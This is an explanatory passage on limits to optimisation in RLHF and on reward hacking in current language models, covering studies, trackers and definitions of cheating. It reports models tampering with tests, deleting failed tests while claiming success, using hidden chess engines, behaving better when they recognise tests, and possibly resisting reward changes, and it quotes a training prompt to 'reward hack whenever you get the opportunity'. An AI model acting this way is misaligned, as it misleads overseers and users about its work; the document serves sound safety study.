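The usual limit in RLHF is a KL penalty. It works as follows:

1. The developer keeps a copy of the starting model.
2. During training, the system earns the reward model's score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from that copy.
3. The system therefore moves away from its old behaviour only where the increase in score outweighs the penalty.

The best policy for this combined objective gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$. Suppose the starting model gives a worthless answer once in 1,000 times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 5 points above all the others. The trained model then gives the worthless answer 1.2% of the time with $\beta = 2$, 13% with $\beta = 1$, and 96% with $\beta = 0.5$. If the error is 10 points, the figure is 96% even with $\beta = 1$. The penalty therefore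 limits the effect of moderate errors but not large ones, and the developer has to choose $\beta$ without knowing how large the errors are.

Early stopping has the same aim but needs no change to the objective:

1. The developer saves copies of the system during training.
2. People, or a better reward model than the one used in training, judge samples from each copy.
3. The developer keeps the copy with the best results and discards the later ones.

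The reward used in training keeps rising after true quality has peaked, so it cannot be used to decide when to stop. Early stopping therefore requires independent measurements of quality, which the proxy reward was meant to make unnecessary, but only a few copies of the model need to be measured.

Gao and colleagues compared the two limits and found that, at any given KL divergence, systems trained with a penalty were no better than systems trained without one. The penalty only made training settle earlier, much like stopping it early. They warned that the result could depend on their training settings.

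A developer can also train a new reward model on fresh comparisons and continue, which is a practical form of the second way to avoid the theorem's conclusion. If the total distance $d$ is divided into $k$ rounds, their formula for reinforcement learning predicts an additional gain of $b\,d\log k$. They derived this prediction from simplifying assumptions and did not test it.

### Quantilization

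Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, proposed a limit that comes with a guarantee. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the problem with a machine that has to make money on the stock market and does not care whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, does not choose the action with the highest score:

1. Start from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as what people do in the same job.
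2. Rank these actions by the proxy.
3. Keep the top fraction $q$, for example the best 1%.
4. Choose at random among those, in proportion to how common they were to begin with.

No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was. If costs are never negative, it follows that

$$\text{expected cost} \le \frac{1}{q} \times \text{expected cost of an ordinary action}$$

Suppose people doing the job cause a serious accident once in a million actions. With $q$ = 1%, the quantilizer causes at most one accident per 10,000 actions on average, even if every dangerous action has a top score. A system that always chose the highest-scoring action might cause an accident every time. Best-of-$n$ has a similar guarantee, with $n$ in place of $1/q$, because $n$ tries are at most $n$ times as likely to include a dangerous action as a single try is.

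The guarantee offers little protection if the ordinary actions are themselves harmful. It also applies to each decision separately, so over a million decisions, the system in the example could cause 100 accidents where people would have caused one. A series of fairly ordinary steps can also add up to a very unusual plan, so it is safer to apply the method to whole plans than to single steps.

Safety is costly here as well. If the proxy were perfect and quality followed a bell curve, the quantilizer would achieve:

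| $q$ | Average gain, in standard deviations | Most that expected cost can multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.75 | 10 times |
| 1% | 2.67 | 100 times |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 1,000 times |

Lowering $q$ from 1% to 0.1% raises the gain by about a quarter and the possible harm tenfold, so a fairly cautious $q$ loses little of the gain. However, the same bound limits good surprises, so a brilliant strategy that people try once in a million times becomes at most 100 times as likely when $q$ is 1%.

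### Rare, huge errors

A KL penalty has no such guarantee, and how well it works depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward as true quality plus an error. They call the error heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential as that size grows, as with stock-market returns.

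A system can add about one point to its average reward by producing an error of size $t$ once in every $t$ answers. The table gives the KL divergence this requires, for a heavy tail in which the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$ and a light tail in which it is $e^{-t}$:

| Error size $t$ | KL needed with the heavy tail | KL needed with the light tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.99 |
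| 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | 1.00 |

If the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, the system can earn arbitrarily high reward for almost no penalty while its answers get no better on average. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, loosening the penalty lets true quality grow without limit.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found them consistent with light tails. They also searched for nonsense text with very high scores. Using the highest-scoring example in 1% of answers would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by only 0.026.

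This is reassuring about heavy tails, but Gao and colleagues still saw quality decline, probably because errors and true quality are related. If a reward model has learned to score long answers highly, for example, its largest errors may be on rambling answers that people dislike. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain how well RLHF has worked. Developers could cap the reward to rule out huge errors, but a cap can distort the goal. For example, a capped reward would penalise a trading system no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

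### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose a different penalty in *Correlated Proxies*. They call a reward a correlated proxy if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive during ordinary behaviour. They say reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than ordinary behaviour would.

One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars can influence the flow. Average speed is a good proxy for short journeys when people drive normally. But self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while the cars stuck on the slip roads never arrived.

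Their penalty differs from the usual one in two ways. It compares the situations that the system gets into, as well as its actions, with those of ordinary behaviour. In a simulation of diabetes care, giving slightly less insulin each time hardly changed the actions but eventually led to dangerous glucose levels. The penalty also uses the chi-squared divergence ($\chi^2$), which rises much faster than KL when a system does something that was once very rare. Measuring gains in standard deviations, they prove that

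$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

With $r = 0.8$, a proxy gain of 1 and a $\chi^2$ of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If the system had to move further, to a $\chi^2$ of 4, for the same proxy gain, the bound would be below zero and would not guarantee any improvement.

The table shows the true reward (higher is better) in four of their tests. In the chatbot test, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward.

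| Test | Ordinary behaviour | No limit | KL penalty on actions | New penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Without a limit, every system did worse than ordinary behaviour. The new penalty clearly beat the usual one in the glucose test, but beat it only slightly for the chatbot, where each answer ends the task, so comparing situations adds nothing. However, the table shows each penalty at its best strength, which the researchers chose using the true reward. A developer without the true reward would have to guess the strength, although the new penalty worked over a wider range of strengths.

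### Very capable systems and fixed objectives

A limit on optimisation that suits today's AI systems may not suit much more capable ones. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about human preferences a reward would need to contain to be safe without any such limit. They study objectives based on outcomes, regardless of the actions that led to them.

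In one example, a coding agent manages software for an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator that tests its code, and the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. An agent acting at random would be useless, but it would be unlikely to do this much damage.

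Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between two baselines, acting at random and competently pursuing an arbitrary goal. To stay above the threshold, the reward must contain at least

$$\frac{1}{p} \times D$$

bits of information about what people want. Here $p$ is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. $D$ is larger when the threshold is further above what an arbitrary goal would achieve. If the threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary goal achieves about 0.001, $D$ is about 4 bits. If $p$ is one in a billion, the reward needs 4 billion bits. A comparison between two answers provides at most one bit, and the largest dataset in Aouad and colleagues' experiments had 300,000 comparisons.

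The theorem's weak point is its assumption that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this only by grouping outcomes into clusters of equally good outcomes, with no relation between clusters. Human preferences have far more structure, so someone who knows that one blackout is bad can infer a lot about other disasters. Language models also learn about human preferences from enormous amounts of text, not just from comparisons. The theorem is therefore better evidence that patching a reward one loophole at a time will fail than evidence that no fixed reward can be safe.

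They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". No matter how little information designers can convey, there is some reward and some moderate amount of optimisation that will do better than acting at random. The proof does not show how to find that amount or how large the improvement would be. It is still an open question whether continual updating would remove the need to limit optimisation.

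### Incomplete contracts

Lawyers and economists have long dealt with contracts that leave things out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract between an employer and a worker. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it does not mention hurricanes or rotten peas. People leave such gaps because they cannot foresee everything, drafting is expensive, and a court may be unable to verify some facts. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose and expect to renegotiate when they know more.

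Economists have made a similar case for weaker optimisation. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when only some parts of a job can be measured, it can be better to reward those parts less strongly. In their example, a fixed salary can be better for a teacher because bonuses for test scores would encourage the teacher to spend time on test preparation instead of creative problem-solving.

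Courts and social norms also supply terms that a contract leaves out, and reward functions lack this support. Suppose a robot earns reward for each box it carries across a room, and a vase stands in its path. If the reward does not mention vases, the robot has no reason to avoid it. A human mover with an equally brief contract would walk around the vase, because if she broke it, a court might make her pay for it, customers might stop hiring her, and she would probably feel guilty.

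Several things fill part of this role for an AI system. A language model trained on human writing can usually infer that its user would not want a broken vase. But inferring a norm is not enough if training rewards breaking it, and some coding models have learned to exploit the tests that grade them. A reward model based on human judgements can penalise breaking the vase even if nobody listed that in advance. Developers can also write general principles and have people or other AI systems apply them to new cases.

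None of these fully replaces a court. Neither party controls a court, and it rules after the event, with information the parties lacked when they signed. A developer usually builds the reward model before the system meets new situations. Errors in the reward model are also much more likely to matter than a court's errors, because the system optimises against the model over many thousands of graded answers, whereas a mover may never go to court. Human reviewers who examine the system's behaviour in use and can change its reward come closest to acting as a court. They also provide the updating that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second escape requires.

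A human worker who is asked to renegotiate a contract may demand payment before accepting new terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a sufficiently strategic AI system might similarly resist a change to its reward, or withhold information that would prompt one. One proposal is to make the system uncertain about its true objective, so that it values a correction as information about that objective.

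### The cost of holding back

Like the multiplier on a bank's risk figure, a limit on optimisation has a drawback even when the measure is right. Laidlaw and colleagues' tests give an idea of how much improvement a limit can give up. In the traffic test, the KL penalty achieved 70% of the improvement over ordinary behaviour that came from training on the true reward. It achieved almost none of that improvement in the pandemic test, and its result in the glucose test was worse than ordinary behaviour. The new penalty achieved 84% in the traffic test, 11% in the pandemic test and 86% in the glucose test.

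The over-optimisation curve suggests that a developer who is unsure where the peak lies often loses little by stopping early, and saves a lot of computing. In the worked example, choosing among six answers captured about three quarters of the best possible gain, and choosing among 22,000 did no better.

Limiting optimisation sacrifices the most when the aim is to find something people would never have tried. A Go system that has to stay close to human play, for example, would rarely find moves like the AlphaGo move that surprised human experts. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so there is no reason to limit optimisation. The same is true of a mathematical proof if a computer checks it and the statement being proved is the intended one. Finding a cure for a disease is harder, because researchers want the system to go beyond what people know how to do, but no reward captures every side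 effect. A limit on optimisation could rule out the best treatments along with the dangerous ones. For such tasks, it may be better to let the system search widely, then test the candidates on the outcomes patients care about before anyone uses them.

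## Reward hacking in current language models

Reward hacking means scoring well on a reward or test in a way its designers did not intend. The usual early example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire and crashed into other boats, yet scored on average 20% more than human players.

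OpenAI suggested human demonstrations and human feedback as remedies, and developers now train chatbots on both. Developers also use automatic checks for programming and mathematics, and language models have learned to exploit these checks much as the boat exploited the targets.

### Training on automatic checks

Developers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards:

1. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as repairing a program.
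2. A checking program gives an attempt 1 if it passes the tests or reaches the right final answer, and 0 if it does not.
3. Training makes the behaviour in the successful attempts more likely.

The third step treats all passes alike. Suppose a model tampers with the tests in one of every 100 attempts. If it also solves an easy task honestly in 80 of those attempts, 1 of its 81 passes comes from cheating. If it solves a hard task honestly only once, half of its passes come from cheating. Hard tasks therefore reinforce cheating much more strongly.

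In 2025, *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* reported that o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, when asked to beat a chess engine, often hacked the test instead of playing normally. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only when the researchers told them normal play would not work. Similar behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that the agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2%. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported the tests as converted.

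Researchers usually cannot measure reward hacking exactly, because they have no perfect check to compare the tests with. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides one for an arithmetic puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file that states the puzzle and the file that tests the answer, and training rewards it for passing the test. The researchers separately check the answer against the original puzzle, and count an attempt as reward hacking if it passes the test but does not solve the puzzle.

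When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight small open models this way directly, only two learned to cheat, and the others got better at the puzzle. The researchers then took the six that had not learned to cheat and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before applying the same reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, as developers commonly do, and 1.2% of these were cheats. After the reinforcement learning, two of the six models cheated in over 96% of attempts. Some models stopped using correct methods they had already learned, and the cheating carried over to other programming tasks.

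Susceptibility varied widely between models. Llama 3.1-8B almost never cheated, even after seeing the examples. The tests in this experiment were also unusually easy to alter. The 96% is therefore a poor guide to how often commercial models cheat, but the experiment does show how cheating can pass from one model to another through a filter meant to select good answers.

### Changing the reward

Besides limiting optimisation, for instance with a KL penalty, developers can try to improve the reward. In the arithmetic puzzle, a stricter check that tests the answer against a copy of the puzzle the model cannot edit would solve the problem completely. Real software rarely has such an exact check, and the flawed tests in coding benchmarks show how hard it is to write one.

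Even a perfect check of the final answer does not assess how the model found it. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) discusses models that solve science problems by guessing and verifying answers instead of deriving them. It offers the untested conjecture that when training rewards only the answer, guessing is always better than giving up. The paper suggests penalising bad methods as well as wrong answers, which would require someone or something to judge the method.

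To assess work that no test covers, developers can use a reward model trained on human choices or ask another AI model to judge it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the faults of each method. The reward model learns to use features that people tend to approve of, such as an authoritative tone or neat formatting. An AI judge is cheaper but has blind spots that the model in training can learn to exploit.

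A written rubric breaks the judgement into separate criteria. For a coding task, one criterion might be that the final report mentions any test the agent deleted. A rubric is more specific than asking a judge whether the work is good, but the judge still has to recognise when the model has met a criterion. Wang and colleagues therefore list rubric grading, along with reward models and AI judges, as a setting where models can learn to game the evaluator.

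| Change to the reward | What it can fix | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter tests | Known ways of passing without doing the task | Anything the tests do not measure, including the method |
| Reward model based on human choices | Qualities that a program cannot check | Answers that only look good to people |
| AI judge | The cost of human judgements | The judge's own biases and blind spots |
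| Written rubric | Vague or inconsistent standards | Missing criteria, and work that only appears to meet the criteria |

Retraining the judge on the model's latest answers may help, but Wang and colleagues warn that the judge and the model can develop the same blind spots. They attribute all these faults to the information lost when a developer reduces many human values to one score, so that a sound proof and an invented one may get the same reward. This explanation is close to the incomplete-proxy theorem and suggests using several kinds of checks that make different errors. For example, it is harder to fool both an exact test of the answer and a judge of the method than to fool either one alone.

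Developers also contain the problem by restricting what models can access, and OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their testing and training in 2026, according to *Anthropic has some alignment problems*.

### Cheating that spreads to other behaviour

Training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave elsewhere, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In the first experiments, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then lied about facts, gave dangerous medical advice and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code.

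In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar effect from reward hacking. They used reinforcement learning in the company's production setting, where the model wrote out its reasoning before each answer and the grader saw only the answer. Models that learned to cheat there also behaved worse on unrelated prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that after further training on human feedback, the model's misbehaviour depended on the context.

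One explanation is that a model that cheats repeatedly learns to treat the grader's approval as a separate goal from doing the task. Another is that training on bad behaviour makes the model act more like a bad character in general. Under either explanation, a flaw in one set of coding tests can affect how a model answers questions about medicine.

### Inoculation prompting

The team at Anthropic substantially reduced the effect with inoculation prompting, in which developers leave the faulty reward in place but tell the model during training that exploiting it is allowed. They remove this permission before anyone uses the model. In the terms used for the Warsaw landing, they change the stated requirement so that the cheating meets it.

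Training is thought to change a model most when its usual behaviour does not earn the reward. If the prompt asks for cheating, the model can cheat because it was asked to, so training should be less likely to make cheating its default. A prompt tested in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tells the model to "reward hack whenever you get the opportunity" because this helps developers find weaknesses in their tests. The paper also found that fine-tuning on synthetic documents did not give this kind of protection.

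*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested the method by fine-tuning a small model, Qwen 2 7B, on coding examples that were all cheats. The model later cheated less and solved more problems correctly if the training examples included an inoculation prompt. With two of the four wordings, it solved more problems correctly than it had before fine-tuning, probably because the cheating examples still taught it correct syntax and how to follow instructions. Prompts unrelated to cheating worked much worse, so the permission to cheat seems to matter.

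This approach leaves the cheating in place during training. Khalifa and colleagues found that models given such a prompt cheated in nearly every training attempt and almost never once the prompt was removed. That is the intended result, but a model learns little about how to solve a puzzle from an attempt that passes by cheating. A developer who wants a model that programs better still has to repair the tests.

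The cheating, or something worse, can also return after training. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models with inoculation prompts, then tested them with other prompts. In one experiment, the training data led GPT-4.1 to adopt Adolf Hitler's persona, and the inoculation prompt was an instruction to adopt "an unexpected character" when roleplaying. Without inoculation, the model gave Hitler as its name in 31% of answers. With inoculation and no prompt at test time, seven of ten trained models did so in at most 1%. When the researchers restored the training prompt, the rate was close to 100%. It was also substantial for some models under an instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters.

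A second experiment came closer to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt asking for them, and then asked it unrelated questions:

| Answers used in training | Misaligned answers when the training prompt is present |
|---|---|
| Written by another model | 21.6% |
| Written by GPT-4.1 itself | 11.6% |

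When GPT-4.1 had learned from its own answers, prompts that resembled the training prompt, or asked for the opposite, triggered no misaligned answers. This is reassuring for Anthropic's use of the method, although learning from its own answers did not clearly help another model, Qwen3-32B. The wording of the inoculation prompt also matters, since a different one in the Hitler experiment prevented the persona from returning except under very similar prompts.

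Dubiński and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on artificial data, so we cannot infer from their percentages how a commercial model would behave. Their results do show that a developer should test an inoculated model with prompts that resemble its training, including ones that forbid cheating, which a user might well write. The researchers think the method can still be worthwhile because it reduces misbehaviour under ordinary prompts.

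The alternatives have similar limits. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of ordinary conversations and 20% insecure code, it gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions. When they asked it to format its answers like code, the figure was 22.3%. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes labelling training examples by the strength of the evaluation behind them, so that the model can learn how behaviour differs under weak and strong checks. Its two experiments are small and meant only to show that the idea can work.

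### A public count of cheating

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026, allowing outsiders to compare models. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

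| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The order near the top is uncertain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact distance from its nearest rivals is hard to judge. But the difference between 4% and 60% is far too large to be chance. Two Google models are more than 50 points apart, which shows that developers can reduce cheating.

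An average over 25 scenarios can give the same score to models that pose different risks. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%, as does a model that cheats in one of every 25 runs in every scenario. A user could avoid the scenario where the first model cheats, but would have to check all of the second model's work. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which helps readers distinguish these cases. It keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them. Like many auditors, it has a possible conflict of interest because it sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself.

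Any such count also depends on how well the auditors detect cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks from the Cybench benchmark and had each attempt audited individually. Cheating was involved in 37.1% of passes, and excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. An earlier NIST audit found cheating in only 0.3% of Cybench logs. Because one figure is a share of passes and the other a share of logs, and the audits covered different models, the gap does not show that NIST missed most of the cheating. NIST describes its figures as what its current tool detected, not as absolute claims about any model.

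### What the model expects the grader to reward

A model can avoid cheating because its developers want honest work, or because it expects the grader to penalise dishonest work. Both motives produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards honesty. In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research, a safety research organisation, and OpenAI published *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, which presents a way to tell the two motives apart. They call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

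This differs from reward hacking. A model can skip difficult tests out of habit without representing a grader at all, while a reward-seeking model may behave perfectly because it expects good behaviour to score well. The method works as follows:

1. An AI system writes thousands of false documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one behaviour and another authority prefers the opposite. The other authority may be users or OpenAI's leadership.
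2. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents.
3. They fine-tune a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
4. They give both copies the same tasks and compare what they do.

If $f$ is the behaviour of interest, the result is

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate of } f \text{ when the grader prefers it} - \text{rate of } f \text{ when the grader prefers the opposite}$$

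The second authority is necessary because a model that learns only about the grader's preference may assume that users share it, and so follow it in order to help them. When the two authorities disagree, the model has to choose which one to follow.

The team used checkpoints, or saved copies, from training that improved the abilities of OpenAI's o3 and included no safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it cannot finish the task without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

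| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding evaluations, the model also followed the grader more closely on trivial coding style as training went on, on average, though the size of the trend varied between evaluations. Its response to disagreements that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little.

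To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a known authority and checked that the measurement identified that authority. They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat. Its average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, notes that the gap changed much less in a second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5. Its trainers had also judged its habit of cheating to be weaker.

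This is good evidence that training for ability alone can increase reward-seeking. It does not show how the finished o3 behaves, because the checkpoints had no safety training. The method also measures an effect that reading a model's reasoning can miss. On the team's evaluations, both checkpoints wrote about graders in 30 to 32% of transcripts, but the effect of beliefs about the grader on the broken promises grew almost fivefold between them.

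### Why a falling count is ambiguous

Suppose a model recognises a share $r$ of tests and never cheats in those. In the others it cheats at its usual rate, $u$. The test then records

$$\text{observed cheating} = (1-r)\,u$$

Suppose a model cheats on 20% of the tasks it does not recognise as tests ($u$ = 20%) and never cheats on those it does. If it recognises one test in ten, its measured cheating rate is 18%. If its successor has the same $u$ but recognises nine tests in ten, the measured rate falls to 2%, although cheating on tasks that do not look like tests is as common as before. Better training could produce the same fall by reducing $u$ to about 2.2% while the model still recognises one test in ten, so the measured rate alone is not enough to tell which change occurred.

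Apollo Research asks whether the recent fall in visible misbehaviour means that models are better aligned or that they are better at doing what they think a grader rewards. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* raises the same doubt about the good results OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra. Researchers cannot always tell which explanation is right by reading the model's reasoning. By the end of one capabilities training run, OpenAI found the reasoning so elaborate that in some scenarios its staff struggled to tell whether the model thought it was being tested.

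A model that recognises tests may still be safe in use. If it often mistakes real work for a test, it will behave well in real work too. Recognition matters most when the model can tell tests from real work, and a test score gives little evidence of whether it can.

Records of real work avoid part of the problem, because nobody set them up as tests. Zhang's 2% comes from such records, but it measures false claims of success and cannot be compared directly with the tracker. Redwood Research's April 2026 essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that models still exaggerate their results and hide problems, mostly on large or difficult tasks that a program cannot easily check. If that pattern persists, a tracker of easily scored tasks would underestimate such behaviour even if the models recognised none of them as tests.

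### What counts as cheating

Counts also differ because researchers define cheating differently. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, gave the first formal definition in 2022: reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect reward leads to poor performance on the true one. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule. The table applies four definitions to the boat from 2016.

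| Who uses it | What counts | Does the boat count? |
|---|---|---|
| Skalse and colleagues | Optimising the reward worsens true performance | Yes |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Passing the test without doing the task | Yes |
| UK AISI | Leaving the permitted scope or breaking an explicit rule | No, because it only played the game |
| Gray Swan | Tampering with the scorer, undermining the goal or crossing a boundary | Probably, because it undermined the goal |

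Gray Swan defines reward hacking broadly enough to include a scenario in which an agent, asked to free up storage space, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a collection of 3,607 unverified user reports, has separate categories for destructive actions and overeagerness. It labels 43.4% of its reports as overeagerness and 6.0% as reward hacking. Moving the boundary between those two categories could multiply the number of reward hacks counted in the same reports.

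Even with an agreed definition of reward hacking, a task's instructions may be unclear. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra plays one game of chess against a strong program. The instructions describe the game as a test of "your ability to play chess", and only a win scores. In all 20 games, Astra used a chess engine that was available on the computer and did not mention this in its final report. It won 19 and drew one.

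Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model can work out by its own knowledge and reasoning. The definition did not mention engines. Astra stopped using the engine in all five games and lost every one. Hoang next tried 41 shorter wordings and ran ten new games with each of the best five:

| Change to the instructions | Games with engine use |
|---|---|
| None | 20 of 20 |
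| Full definition of "your own ability" | 0 of 5 |
| "Your own reasoning" in place of "your ability" | 1 of 10 |
| Three short definitions that mention reasoning | 0 of 10 each |
| Short definition: "Your own knowledge" | 3 of 10 |

With only five games, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no use even if Astra used the engine 45% of the time under the full definition. But the results with the short definitions point the same way, and together the two sets of results leave little doubt that the wording made a large difference.

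Hoang concludes that the original result may show a misunderstanding rather than a deliberate violation, since developers train Astra to use tools and could reasonably want it to use this one. A commenter, Brendan Long, replied that this is little comfort, because Hoang could try dozens of wordings and see which worked, while a user has to know beforehand that the model will do what was intended. Both points are sound, since a model can be unreliable without knowingly breaking a rule. A misunderstanding in 20 games out of 20 is a serious fault for people who need to rely on the model.

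Unclear rules cannot explain all the cheating that auditors find. Kouremetis told models to solve the cybersecurity tasks legitimately. The strictest version of the instructions also listed what was forbidden and warned that cheating would mean failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight of the 22 models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before. UK AISI found cheating in all five models it tested. When asked afterwards, the models called their conduct wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

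Whether a behaviour counts as a hack depends partly on what the researchers intended. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers, and the same kind of search produced both exploits and AlphaGo's celebrated move. A reward-hacking tracker could make its counts easier to interpret by running each scenario twice, once with ordinary instructions and once with instructions that explicitly forbid the shortcut. The first rate would estimate how often users get something other than what they wanted, and the second how often the model breaks an explicit rule.
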